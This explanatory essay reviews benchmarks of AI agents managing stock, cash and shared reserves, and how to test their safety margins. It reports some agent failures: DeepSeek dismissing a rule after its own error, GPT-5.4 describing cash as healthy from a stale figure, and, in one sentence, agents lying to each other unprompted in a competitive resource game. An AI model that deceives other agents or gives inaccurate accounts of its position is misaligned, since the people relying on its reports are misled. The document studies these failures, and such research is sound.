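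Suppose the shop has one tent, and a customer has booked it from day 10. A walk-in customer who takes it from day 5 to day 8 normally causes no conflict, because the shop can have it clean again by day 9. If the walk-in keeps it until day 10, the booking fails. The software accepts bookings without checking whether the equipment will be available, so the agent has to check. The agent can protect a booking by limiting how many units walk-ins may have on particular dates.

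A failed booking costs the shop the rent plus compensation, from a quarter of the first day's price with a week's notice to all of it on the day. Turning away a walk-in costs the shop that customer's rent. The two errors cost fairly similar amounts, so the test is poor evidence of how an agent would behave if a shortage cost 60 times as much as a surplus.

The agents could also see a calendar of weekends and public holidays, which bring more customers and, on holidays, later returns. The timing of these peaks was therefore known in advance, though their size was uncertain. Huang and colleagues give no separate results for those days.

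Each model ran the shop once in each of two simulated worlds. Its score was the growth in the shop's net worth, which is cash plus the resale value of the equipment, minus debts. The models were compared with a fixed rule called Calendar, which stocks twelve products at fixed prices and allows one day for cleaning. Calendar accepts a booking only if it looks profitable and causes no projected conflict, and it keeps 500 yuan in cash when it restocks.

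| Agent | Average gain (yuan) | Pending bookings short of equipment | Bookings honoured | Days when it blocked a safe, profitable rental (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.1 Sol | 2,557 | 6% | 96% | 10 |
| Calendar (fixed rule) | 1,120 | not measured | 92% | not measured |
| GPT 6 Luna | 947 | 9% | 94% | 25 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 736 | 21% | 85% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 636 | 7% | 91% | 9 |
| Kimi K3 | 155 | 22% | 81% | 18 |
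| GLM 5.2 | −231 | 31% | 73% | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | −573 | 34% | 79% | 10 |

The shortage figures come from a check at the end of each day, which projected whether the shop would have the equipment for every pending booking.

Only Sol beat the fixed rule, Calendar, in both worlds. Calendar delivered an average of 157 bookings to Opus's 297, but it made more money because it spent less on equipment and operations. Its success may partly reflect the fact that the researchers who built the simulation also chose its prices and stock levels by hand.

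Each model had one run in each world, so the order in the middle of the table could easily change. MiMo, for example, gained 1,198 yuan in one world and 274 in the other. Sol's lead is more convincing because Sol finished more than 1,200 yuan ahead of the next model in both worlds.

### Knowing a rule and applying it

DeepSeek ran short of equipment despite knowing the relevant rules. Every day it received instructions that equipment cannot go out again on the day it comes back, and that confirming a booking does not guarantee stock. By day 39 of one run, it had written the rule against same-day reuse in its notes and cancelled two bookings that conflicted with it. On days 144 and 145 it again planned to rent out sleeping pads on the day they were due back, and two more bookings failed.

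On day 178, DeepSeek counted one usable chair for a booking that needed three. The other chairs were due back on the day of the pickup. DeepSeek had already confirmed the booking, and it treated this mistake as evidence that same-day reuse must be allowed. It carried that conclusion into the next day's notes. The chairs came back on time on day 180 but were still being cleaned when the customer needed them.

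One or two days before pickup, DeepSeek and GLM were still short of equipment for more than 40 percent of their bookings, compared with 8 percent for Sol. DeepSeek and GLM were therefore not just accepting bookings early and arranging the equipment later.

The strongest agents also broke promises despite having information that showed the problem in advance. In one run, Sol accepted a booking for its only long-running lantern for days 90 to 92. Four days later it looked up that booking, then promised the same lantern to someone else for days 89 to 92. It discovered the conflict on day 88, failed to renegotiate and paid 40.50 yuan in compensation. In another case, Opus checked the cleaning queue while preparing for a shortage of chairs four days away. The same check showed that sleeping bags for the next morning's booking would not be ready, but Opus did nothing about them and the booking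 failed.

Part of the inconsistency may come from the set-up. Each simulated day began a new session, in which the agent received a handover message from the day before but had to look up its other notes itself. An agent with continuous memory might make fewer of these mistakes, but DeepSeek had the cleaning rule in its instructions on the day it decided the rule did not apply.

Sol sometimes managed a margin very well. On day 183 of one run, it had six comfortable chairs ready and four more that would finish cleaning before the next morning, when customers would collect seven. It offered two chairs to walk-ins for one day and blocked any further rentals the next day, which left one chair to spare even if both were rented. No walk-in took them, and Sol delivered all five of the next day's bookings.

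In the same run, the agent noticed ten days ahead that it would be one set of cookware short. It had enough cash but had reached the equipment ceiling, so it sold a worn mat, waited a day for the sale to free up room and ordered the cookware. The delivery came two days late, but still three days before the customer.

### Protecting equipment for too long

Luna made the opposite error and reserved too much. On day 134 of one run, it had a three-person sleeping pad ready that was booked for day 146, and it blocked walk-ins from renting the pad until then. When Huang and colleagues replayed day 135 with the walk-in limit raised by one unit, a customer rented the pad until day 139, a week before the booking, and the shop earned almost 10 yuan after cleaning and wear costs.

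The booking justified holding the pad back for the last few days, with some allowance for a late return, but not for twelve days. Similarly, a coming rush doesn't justify turning away a one-hour computing job early in the afternoon.

The researchers repeated this test on 40 days in each run, counting only rentals that left three days for return and cleaning and did not use equipment needed for a booking. Luna had blocked a profitable rental of this kind on 25 of its 80 days, but the missed gains averaged only about 1.7 yuan a day. Over 200 days, that would be about a fifth of the difference between Luna and Sol. This estimate is unreliable because a rental on one day changes what is possible on the next. The test could also miss larger gains because it relaxed the limit on only one product at a time.

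DeepSeek had only 10 such days because it had promised so much of its equipment that many extra rentals would have conflicted with a booking, so the low count is not a sign of good judgement.

### What is the reserved unit worth?

Opus kept most of its bookings but charged too little for them. Huang and colleagues found 77 bookings that Opus and Sol had both completed for the same customer, with the same equipment on the same dates. Opus charged less in 75 of them, and its total rent was 30 percent lower in one world and 37 percent lower in the other. It charged 33 yuan for each of two four-day rentals of a table, chairs and cookware, while Sol charged 60. Opus later passed up other offers because it had already promised the cookware.

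Some agents compared values well once a specific conflict arose. DeepSeek found that two bookings due the next day needed the same sleeping bag and pad. It paid 7.86 yuan in compensation to cancel the booking worth 13.20 yuan and kept the one worth 73.50. The decision was right, but DeepSeek could have avoided the payment by checking before it accepted both bookings.

Opus faced a similar choice when it was one tent short for a booking worth 29 yuan. A new tent cost about 90 yuan and would have arrived in time, while cancelling six days ahead cost 5.18 yuan. Opus chose, probably sensibly, to stay one tent short and cancel the booking, reasoning that a new tent would not earn enough in the few weeks left in the season.

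Inventory tests measure valuation more directly, because the newsvendor's critical ratio provides a benchmark. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026) told models the profit on each sale and the cost of holding each unsold unit, then had them order stock over many periods. In some cases the two amounts were equal, giving a critical ratio of 0.50. In others the profit was 19 times the holding cost, giving a ratio of 0.95. An agent that weighs these amounts properly should have stock left over much more often in the second case.

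The results for Gemini 3 Flash, one of three models tested, show how often stock was left over:

| Who sets the order | Critical ratio 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard formula | 47% | 53% | 60% |
| Formula, using the model's forecast | 59% | 64% | 69% |
| Model, after seeing the formula's advice | 67% | 71% | 74% |
| Model alone | 74% | 75% | 76% |

The model alone held almost the same stock whatever a shortage cost, so it held too much when shortages were cheap and too little when they were expensive. On the battery owner's original bell curve, raising the critical ratio from 0.50 to 0.95 should increase the reserve from 60 to about 85 MWh. An agent that moved only from the 74th to the 76th percentile would increase it from 69.5 to 70.8 MWh.

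Even the formula fell far short of 95 percent, because orders took time to arrive and some never came. The change from one cost to another is therefore a better measure than the level. The formula still responded well when it used the model's forecasts, so poor forecasts are not the main reason for the model's weak response. Arithmetic is not the whole explanation either, because the model also responded weakly when it was given the formula's recommended order.

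### Stock that is still on its way

Arithmetic does matter when orders take time to arrive. If a shop needs 100 units, has 20 and is waiting for 60, it should order 20 more. A manager who overlooks the 60 will order 80 and end up with 60 too many. Baek and colleagues found that models sometimes lost track of stock in transit, and the model working alone did especially badly when every order took four periods.

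The formula did worse than the model when orders could get lost. In a third of the 1,320 cases, each order had a one-in-four chance of never arriving, and the formula still counted lost orders as on their way. The model could detect that something had gone wrong. In these cases the formula earned 15 percent of the ideal profit, which assumes that the shop meets all demand and never has leftovers. The model alone earned 35 percent, and the model with the formula's advice earned 39 percent.

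Across all cases, the model with advice also scored highest, at 54 percent, compared with 49 percent for the model alone and 45 percent for the formula alone. When orders arrived reliably, the best method used the model to forecast demand and the formula to set the quantity. The model was better at recognising trends and seasons, such as the likely demand for swimwear. When demand varied randomly around a steady average, the formula scored 80 percent and the model 65 percent, partly because the model mistook random variation for patterns.

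In a classroom experiment with 69 participants, people improved the results further when they made the final decision. The model with the formula's advice scored 48 percent without human help, while people who saw both recommendations and then decided scored 53 percent. When people could only give the model guidance every four periods, the score was 46 percent.

The tested models were Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini, which are smaller, cheaper versions of their makers' systems. Larger models, which were not tested, may respond better to costs.

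### A downturn that nobody announced

Cash is a reserve that an agent can often increase, but only if it acts early. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* introduces EnterpriseArena, a simulation in which an agent spends 132 months as the finance chief of a lending company that starts with $15 million. Each month the agent can look up information and then must request funding, close the books or do nothing. A request can fail or bring in as little as 70 percent of the amount requested. The money takes one to six months to arrive, and the company goes under if its cash falls below zero.

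The first round of tests, in March 2026, compared eleven models with two experienced finance professionals. Both professionals survived all 132 months, but most model runs failed. The failures clustered between months 40 and 60, when economic conditions turned from good to bad. The professionals built up more than $150 million in the first 20 months, while most models stayed near their original $15 million. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, was the exception. It built up about $100 million at its peak and survived in 80 percent of its runs. A version of Qwen3.5 with more than 40 times as many parameters survived in only 20 percent of its runs.

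Nobody had told the agents when the downturn would come, so their task was closer to running a state's rainy-day fund than to preparing for a known peak.

GPT-5.4 failed in every run. In one, it misjudged the company's cash position, a mistake it could have avoided. In the first month it read the accounts and correctly concluded that new loans were using up cash, so the company had to slow its growth or raise money soon. It then ran a forecast on default assumptions, which showed cash rising, and dropped the concern. Over the next 26 months it raised no money, and in 15 of them it looked nothing up. Near the end it described cash as healthy at $6.3 million when only $0.55 million was left, because it was using the previous month's figure. The company failed a month later.

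Each lookup took $5,000 off the final score. Checking the bank balance every month for eleven years would have cost $660,000, a small amount for a company that began with $15 million.

The larger Qwen3.5 model did the opposite but failed in a similar way. It ran forecast after forecast and didn't request funding until month 33, when it had $261,000 left. Funding could take six months to arrive, and the company ran out of cash before it arrived.

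The reported survival rate for model runs in the first round was 16 percent, but a plain average of the eleven models' rates is 19 percent. Leaving out Gemini 3.1 Pro gives exactly 16 percent, so the reported figure may not include that model. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* reports that 15.4 percent of runs survived in a larger set of tests, with 23 models and four ways of building the agent. Larger models were again not reliably better. Stronger models have appeared since the first round, so its survival rates mainly describe the models of early 2026.

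EnterpriseArena's scoring also favours large reserves, since it clearly penalises running short but barely penalises holding too much. In the first round, a surviving company's score was five times its revenue over the past year plus its cash, minus the charge for lookups. The score did not subtract outstanding debt or account for the shares sold to raise money. The professionals raised $207 million on average, and the $137 million they had at the end made up about 90 percent of their score. An agent could therefore score well by raising as much money as possible and leaving it in the bank, even though a real company's shareholders would probably object.

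### Payroll and cash cushions

Other tests require agents to have cash ready on a known date. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) simulated a startup whose payroll was due on the first business day of every month. Agents began with $200,000 and a fixed staff. They earned money from projects with deadlines, and missing a deadline cost them 35 percent of the advertised fee. Each completed project also raised salaries, so a company that took on too many poorly paid projects could run out of cash.

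Only three of twelve models consistently finished with more money than they started with. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of $1.27 million. Each turn began with a summary of the agents' cash, the monthly payroll and roughly how long the money would last, so the agents did not have to discover the payroll themselves.

Many failures came from agents overestimating their spare staff time. About a third of the clients offered well-paid projects that needed far more work than stated, and these clients accounted for 47 percent of bankruptcies. As in Texas in 2023, the reported margin was larger than the real one. Some agents also assigned the same employees to too many projects at once, which left less of their time for each project.

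An agent could identify the bad clients only from its own record of missed deadlines. It saw just the last 20 turns and anything it had written on a notepad, so without a note it could not remember a bad client it had dealt with 50 turns earlier. Notepad use was the strongest predictor of success, yet two-thirds of the runs had no list of clients to avoid. This does not prove that notes would make a weak agent succeed, because better models may both keep better notes and make better decisions.

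He and colleagues wanted delayed consequences because Vending-Bench and Vending-Bench 2, in which an agent runs a vending machine, give quick feedback. If the agent sets a bad price, sales fall the next day. An agent that draws down a reserve, by contrast, may see only good results until the peak arrives.

Too much caution with cash can also go badly. In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), agents ran a software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any run above $1 million, and all the models did worse than a fixed rule.

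Claude Opus 4.7 began cutting spending and preserving cash early. Opus 4.8 explored widely at first, then became more passive once it had built up a reserve. It attracted more customers than Fable 5 but had lost them all partway through the simulation. Fable 5 kept a smaller customer base throughout and continued adjusting its strategy until late in the run. With only three runs per model, Chen and colleagues cannot establish that passivity caused the losses. It is a plausible cause because product quality in the simulation depends on continued spending, and competitors keep raising customers' expectations. Cutting development spending preserves cash at first but later reduces income.

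## What happens when several agents draw on the same reserve?

Each agent in these tests had its own stock and cash. When several agents share a reserve, an agent that saves a unit gives up all the value of using it now, and another agent may use it later.

Suppose four owners share the 100 MWh battery. Any of them can sell energy at 3 pm and keep the $80, but they split the cost of a shortage equally. A missing MWh then costs each owner $1,250 instead of $5,000. Owners who consider only their own accounts keep selling until

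80 = 1,250 × probability that the need exceeds what is left.

With four owners, the reserve is 83 MWh instead of 92. The chance of falling short rises from 1.6 to 6.4 percent, and the owners together are about $900 a day worse off. With ten owners, the reserve falls to 75 MWh. With 63 owners, each one's share of the cost of a missing MWh is less than $80, so they sell everything even though they all know the peak is coming.

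### The fish war

Economists call a stock like this a common-pool resource: many users can draw on it, and what one takes is gone for the rest. Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, modelled two countries that fish the same waters year after year. Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, restate the model for two identical countries. If the stock is x and the catches are c₁ and c₂, next period's stock is

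(x − c₁ − c₂)^α,

in units where an unfished stock settles at 1. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and a lower α means faster recovery. Each country values its catch by the logarithm, so extra fish matter less when the catch is already large, and has a discount factor of δ per period.

A planner who controlled both fleets would catch a fraction 1 − αδ of the stock each period. Two self-interested countries that respond to the current stock together catch

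2(1 − αδ) / (2 − αδ).

With α at 0.5 and δ at 0.95, the planner catches 52.5 percent of the stock each period, and the two countries together catch 69 percent. Their stock settles at 0.31 instead of 0.475, so in the long run they catch 14 percent less fish each period than the planner. More patience hardly helps, since with δ close to 1 the countries still catch 67 percent of the stock, compared with the planner's 50 percent.

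In a variant where the remaining stock grows by a fixed percentage each period, sharing can determine whether the fish survive. If that growth rate is 8 percent and δ is 0.95, the stock grows by 2.6 percent per period under the planner but shrinks by 2.3 percent per period when the countries share it.

The countries overfish because each reacts to the stock it sees. If one leaves more fish in the water, the other finds a larger stock and catches more. Amir and Nannerup show that if both countries had to fix all their catches in advance, their selfish choices would match the planner's solution, because neither could take what the other had saved. They suggest that regulators could require such schedules. But the result assumes that growth is certain, and a fixed schedule would be a poor way to manage a reserve for a peak of unknown size.

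The countries can also restrain each other by threatening to overfish. In *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, Cave (1987) let them remember past catches, so that each could fish moderately as long as the other did and return to overfishing if it didn't. With the numbers above, this threat is strong enough to support the planner's solution, but only if each country can see what the other has caught.

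### Four households and a shared reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) gave language-model agents a similar problem. Four copies of the same model each ran a household for 24 rounds, each consisting of a day and a night. A household had 7.25 kWh of surplus energy by day and needed 10 kWh at night, but could switch off 3 kWh of that demand. It could store the surplus in its own battery or contribute to a shared reserve, which could hold 60 kWh and started half full. If all four households kept their surplus, each was normally 2.75 kWh short at night, or 11 kWh in total. Households could request energy from the reserve, and expensive grid power covered anything it could not supply.

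The instructions told each agent to maintain its own supply throughout the run. They warned that drawing the reserve down heavily would lower its future capacity for everyone, but did not ask the agents to preserve it. The agents could see the reserve's level but not each other's requests, and they could not communicate.

Apart from contributions, the reserve refilled each day like a fish stock:

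renewal = r × S × (1 − S/K),

where S is the energy in the reserve, K is its capacity and r is the renewal rate. Renewal peaks at rK/4 when the reserve is half full and stops when it is empty or full. With r at 0.611, a reserve of 30 kWh gains 9.17 kWh in a day, and one of 10 kWh gains only 5.1. Real batteries don't refill this way. The rule makes today's overuse reduce tomorrow's supply, and heavy use also gradually lowered K.

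The demand-to-renewal ratio is the households' steady demand on the reserve divided by the reserve's peak renewal. Here it is 11/9.17, or 1.2. When the ratio is above 1, households that always request everything they need will run the reserve down. At 1.2, they could prevent this if each used about half a kWh less a night.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues measured overuse with the reserve gap, which is the average over all rounds of

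max(0, K/2 − S) / (K/2),

with S measured at the end of each night. If K is 60, a night that ends with 15 kWh counts as 0.5, and one that ends with 30 kWh or more counts as 0.

They also computed two benchmarks. A planner chose one policy for all four households to maximise their combined service, and in the self-interested benchmark each household maximised only its own. Both treated a kWh of grid power as twice as bad as a kWh switched off. The table shows the average gap over ten runs for each model and ratio:

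| | Ratio 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 |
| Planner, discount factor 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested, 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-interested, 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 |

The agents kept the reserve when demand did not exceed peak renewal but overused it when demand was higher. The planner's result shows that they could have avoided the overuse.

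At a ratio of 1.2, the average reserve fell below half of capacity between rounds 5 and 7, and 29 of the 30 runs eventually emptied it. The reserve did not recover because it had no energy left to renew. Each model's households drew at least 93 percent of their grid power in the second half of the run. Grid use alone understates the damage. For roughly the last ten rounds, after the reserve was empty, Grok's households were about 11 kWh short every round, yet they used only 28 kWh of grid power in total. They must have covered most of the difference by switching things off, cutting far more than the half a kWh each that would have been enough earlier.

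### Were the agents impatient?

Grok's gaps almost match those of self-interested households with a discount factor of 0.90 per round. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say the groups behaved like impatient optimisers, but they don't conclude that the models discount the future, because poor planning, a weak grasp of renewal or a failure to coordinate could produce the same pattern.

Another test fits the comparison less well. To check whether slow renewal had caused the problem, it raised r to 0.90 and demand to 16.2 kWh, which kept the ratio at 1.2. The models' gaps rose to between 0.63 and 0.72, much worse than the self-interested benchmark's gap of 0.19 at the same r.

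The self-interested benchmark may also be too favourable. Its households contribute, switch off and request fixed fractions, whatever the level of the reserve. This resembles Amir and Nannerup's model, in which schedules fixed in advance prevent overfishing. Households that could adjust their requests to the level of the reserve might overuse it even at 0.95.

More reasoning helped only Gemini, whose gap at a ratio of 1.2 fell from 0.455 to 0.102. GPT's gap rose to 0.463 and Grok's to 0.581, but these increases were small enough to be due to chance. Even Gemini's average reserve fell below half of capacity at some point.

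GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-flash-lite are small, cheap models, so stronger ones may do better. The agents had no way to agree on limits or to notice who had broken them, which rules out Cave's threats. They didn't know how long the run would last, and scarcity was the same every day, with no announced peak. The experiment therefore tests whether agents limit their use, but not whether they save for a particular evening. The reserve gap would be misleading as a score for saving, because emptying the reserve during the peak may be the correct way to use it.

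### Talking and making rules

Agents that can talk to each other sometimes do better. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents share a resource such as a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The remaining fish double every month up to that limit, so the group can safely catch 50 tons a month from a full lake. The agents choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it.

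Of the fifteen models tested, GPT-4o did best, but it kept the resource going for all twelve months in only 53 percent of runs. Many of the others exhausted it almost immediately. The four best models overused the resource by 22 percent more when they could not talk to each other. Agreements were also fragile, and the survival rate fell to 33 percent when a selfish newcomer joined a group of GPT-4o agents after three months.

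Piatti and colleagues also reminded agents that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount, and groups then lasted four months longer on average. They intended the reminder to prompt a moral question, "What if everybody does that?" But it also included the sustainable amount, so the groups may have lasted longer partly because the agents didn't have to calculate it.

These were the models of 2024. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested newer ones in a version where agents could write binding laws as short programs and vote on them. Each of the five agents needed 7 fish per round. The table shows how often a group lasted all twelve rounds without anyone starving, out of 40 runs:

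| Supply of fish | Without laws | With laws |
|---|---|---|
| Enough throughout | 52.5% | 75% |
| Plenty early, too little later | 5% | 5% |
| Eventually too little for five | 0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row is uncertain because it is not statistically significant after Rehm corrects for multiple comparisons. The second row describes the setup closest to preparing for a peak. The lake could feed everyone on average, but only if the group saved during the early rounds. Laws made no difference to how often the group succeeded.

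In the hardest setting, groups succeeded 2.5 percent of the time. Giving each group a common fund of 100 fish at the start, enough food for nearly three rounds, raised this to 27.5 percent, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. More reasoning raised the success rate by the same amount, but all the groups that succeeded this way survived by removing members.

Agents often proposed such removals but usually voted them down. In a separate test, a law passed 8 percent of the time when the ballot named an agent to be removed immediately, and 55 percent of the time when it named nobody and the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Agents that share a reserve may likewise find it easier to agree on a rule for who gives way at a peak before anyone knows who will lose by it.

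Agents that communicate may also deceive each other. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) reports that agents in a competitive resource game did this even though nobody had told them they could lie. A group that relies on its members' reports of what they have taken may therefore misjudge how much is left.

### Counting the same reserve twice

Several agents can also run short without overusing anything if each counts the same reserve as its own backup. Suppose three utilities each expect a peak of 1,000 MW, own 950 MW and plan to import the remaining 50 MW from the same plant. Each plan balances on its own, but if the plant has only 50 MW to spare and all three peaks fall on the same evening, the utilities will be 100 MW short.

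WECC, which oversees grid reliability in western North America, warned about several parties relying on the same reserve in *The Western Assessment of Resource Adequacy Report* (2020), citing the August 2020 heatwave as an example. This problem was not among the three main factors that the Californian agencies named. The consultancy E3 (2019) had already noted that utilities in the Pacific Northwest relied on market purchases in their separate plans, which "may lead to double counting".

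Sharing a reserve makes sense when the peaks fall at different times, as with tasks on an overcommitted server. Brattle (2026) explains that regional programmes can therefore lower the capacity each utility needs, and that the savings tend to grow with the size of the region. In WECC's simulations, every part of the West had hours at risk without imports, and imports removed most of them. A neighbour is much less likely to have spare power during a heatwave that covers both areas than on an ordinary evening, so each utility should consider how likely that spare power is to be available during its own peak.

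WECC recommends that utilities plan together every year, and its own assessment counts each resource "once and only once". Getting utilities to commit to a shared programme has been harder. According to WECC, participants in the voluntary Western Resource Adequacy Program said in April 2024 that too few of them were ready for binding rules by summer 2026. One difficulty was obtaining enough firm capacity to avoid the programme's charges. In November 2025, Washington state's utility regulator reported that six utilities had decided not to join (Washington UTC, 2025).

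Cloud companies face the same choice with backup servers. The patent text *Compute capacity reservations for disaster recovery scenarios* describes letting customers in different regions reserve the same spare capacity. This works as long as their regions don't fail at the same time.

Software agents can count the same reserve twice within seconds. Suppose two trading agents both read that the battery holds 100 MWh, and each correctly concludes that it can sell 8 MWh and leave 92. If both sell, only 84 MWh remains and the chance of falling short rises to about 5.5 percent. *S-Bus* (2026) calls this a structural race condition, in which two agents read the same version of shared information and both act on it without checking again after the first change. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that neither agent has reasoned badly, so testing each one alone would not reveal the problem.

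A system can catch the double sale by making the second agent read the charge again before it sells. That check does not help if neither agent draws on the battery in the afternoon but both plan to use the same 92 MWh at 6 pm. The charge doesn't change until the peak begins, so each agent sees enough for its own backup every time it checks. To prevent this, the agents have to record their claims on the reserve as well as their withdrawals.

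## How should an agent's handling of margins be tested?

In the battery example, an agent that holds the best reserve, 92 MWh, still runs short on about 1.6 percent of evenings. An agent that holds only 70 MWh has enough on three evenings in four, and on each of those it earns $1,760 more than the first. Anyone who compared them over a single peak would therefore probably prefer the 70 MWh agent, even though its reserve is the worse choice.

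### A clean record

Testing an agent on more simulated peaks makes the estimate of its shortage rate more precise, but only slowly. If an agent's true chance of a shortage at each peak is p, its probability of getting through 100 peaks without one is (1 − p)^100, which drops to 5 percent only when p reaches about 3 percent. A record of 100 peaks without a shortage therefore can't rule out a shortage rate almost twice that of the best reserve.

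The general shortcut is the rule of three, which puts the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the failure rate at about 3/n when n independent trials produce no failures. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug trials, where a side effect that nobody has seen may still exist.

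By this rule, a tester would need to see about 190 peaks without a shortage to show that an agent's shortage rate is below 1.6 percent. But an agent that always held 92 MWh would get through that many peaks without a shortage only about 4 percent of the time, so a test with this requirement would reject nearly every good agent.

Comparing agents takes even longer. An agent that holds 88 MWh runs short on 3.1 percent of evenings, roughly twice as often as one that holds 92. A tester would need about 1,700 peaks for each agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference from shortages alone.

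The trials also have to be independent. Each run of the shared-reserve experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues contained four agents and 24 rounds, but they counted it as one observation because everything in a run depended on the same reserve. Counting the rounds separately would greatly overstate the evidence.

### Scoring the decision

A tester can see how much the agent reserved on every run, even when the evening turns out mild. If the tester knows the costs and the distribution of the need, they can compute the best reserve and score the agent's decision against it. A single reading of the battery is then enough to distinguish a reserve of 92 MWh from one of 88 MWh.

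An agent's reserve will still vary between runs. If the standard deviation is 8 MWh, about 40 runs in each of two situations give the same 80 percent chance of detecting an average difference of 5 MWh.

Inventory researchers already score language models by subtracting the best order from the model's order. *Large Language Newsvendor* (2025) tested GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B on ordering a product that sold for 12 francs, with demand equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300 units. The best order is about 225 units if each unit costs 3 francs, and about 76 if each costs 9 francs.

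Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, measured how far an agent moves from average demand towards the best order. For the battery, this fraction is

(reserve held − 60) / (92 − 60).

An agent that holds 70 MWh has moved 31 percent of the way, and one that holds 90 MWh has moved 94 percent. Zhao and colleagues also checked whether orders correlated with the previous period's demand. The correlation should be zero when each period's demand is independent of the last. If a battery agent gets the same forecast each time but holds more after a bad evening and less after a mild one, it is reacting to chance.

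The benchmark must use only what the agent could have known. For stock that carries over between periods, Zhao and colleagues instead computed the best order with hindsight and measured the distance from it. This would be a bad score for the battery, because the agent that holds 92 MWh would miss the actual need by 32 MWh on average, and the one that holds 70 MWh by only 14.5 MWh. Zhao and colleagues also report costs and stockout rates, which would expose the problem.

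Scoring by distance in MWh also treats holding too much and holding too little as equally bad. Holding 8 MWh too much costs the battery owner about $290 a day, while 8 MWh too little costs about $660. A better score is the expected money each decision gives up compared with the best available choice.

When an agent makes several decisions, the tester should compute the best choice for each one from the agent's position at that time. Suppose the agent sold too much at 3 pm and has 80 MWh when the higher forecast arrives at 5 pm. Selling nothing is now correct and should get full marks. Otherwise one early mistake would lower the score for every later decision.

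This assumes that the agent and the tester are solving the same problem. If the instructions don't give the shortage cost, or don't say that results are judged by their average, an agent that holds 96 MWh may simply be more cautious than the tester.

### Oversampling severe peaks

A good reserve at 3 pm doesn't show how the agent will use it at 6 pm, so the tester also has to run the test through the peak. Severe evenings are the informative ones, but they are rare. The need exceeds 85 MWh on 4.8 percent of evenings, so 200 ordinary runs would include about ten such evenings, and an agent that held 92 MWh would run short about three times.

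The tester can instead run 100 evenings with a need above 85 MWh and 100 with a lower need, then weight the results by how often each kind really occurs. The agent would fall short on about 34 of the severe evenings and none of the others, which gives

0.048 × 0.34 + 0.952 × 0 ≈ 1.6 percent.

The standard error falls from 0.9 to about 0.23 percentage points. Achieving that with ordinary sampling would take more than 3,000 runs.

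This is a simple form of importance sampling. In general, each run gets a weight equal to its real probability divided by its probability in the test. The agent must still see the ordinary forecast, and each run must start with a fresh memory. An agent that remembered severe evenings in half of its previous runs might sensibly reserve a larger margin, and the results would then not reflect how it behaves in real use.

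Reweighting fails when the test includes too few cases of a kind of failure that matters. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage and warns that it can produce very large weights and very unstable estimates. Suppose a gauge fault occurs on 2 percent of real evenings but in only one in 1,000 test runs, because the tester concentrated on high demand. Each failure during a gauge fault would then count 20 times, and the estimate would depend on whether the test happened to include such a failure.

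Sometimes the rare event is the agent's own behaviour. A language model might sell the whole battery once in 5,000 identical afternoons, and choosing severe evenings for the test would not make that more common. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* samples from a different distribution in which failures are more frequent, then weights the results to correct for the change. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model. Their method uses the model's internal activity to identify partly written outputs that seem likely to end in the rare event, and periodically shifts sampling towards them.

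A tester could similarly pause 100 runs of a battery test at 4 pm. They would continue the run with the lowest charge four times, giving each copy a quarter of the original weight, and spend less effort on runs that still look safe. Both papers study what a model writes after a prompt, so it is unclear how well their methods would work for an agent that uses tools all afternoon.

### What each measure misses

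Once the runs are complete, the tester can summarise them in several ways.

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss-of-load probability | Chance that some need goes unmet | How large the shortage is |
| Expected unserved energy | Average amount of unmet need | Whether shortages are small and frequent or large and rare |
| Conditional value at risk | Average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5 percent | Everything that happens on the other evenings |
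| Regret | Result with perfect foresight minus the agent's result | How much of the gap anyone could have avoided |
| Gain over a simple rule | Agent's result minus that of a fixed rule | Whether the rule was any good |

Suppose one agent falls 1 MWh short on 10 percent of evenings and another falls 10 MWh short on 1 percent. Both have the same expected unserved energy, 0.1 MWh per evening. The first agent's loss-of-load probability is ten times higher, but the second's average shortfall on its worst 1 percent of evenings is ten times larger. If the first megawatt-hours lost would have powered lawn sprinklers and the tenth a hospital, the average over the worst 1 percent is the most useful measure.

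The shortage measures also ignore unnecessary holding. An agent that never sold anything could score very well on all three.

Regret counts both errors. It can be measured against the earnings of an owner who knew each evening's need in advance, which would average about $3,110 a day. The best decision without that knowledge earns $200, so even a faultless agent has a regret of about $2,900. An agent that held 60 MWh would also have no regret on an evening when exactly 60 was needed, even though its decision was terrible. Averaging regret over many evenings and subtracting the unavoidable $2,900 corrects for both problems.

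Comparing a sophisticated agent with a simple rule is a useful way to check whether the agent is worth having. Huang and colleagues found that their fixed rule beat most of the models. But beating a rule that always holds 60 MWh would be very little evidence of an agent's worth.

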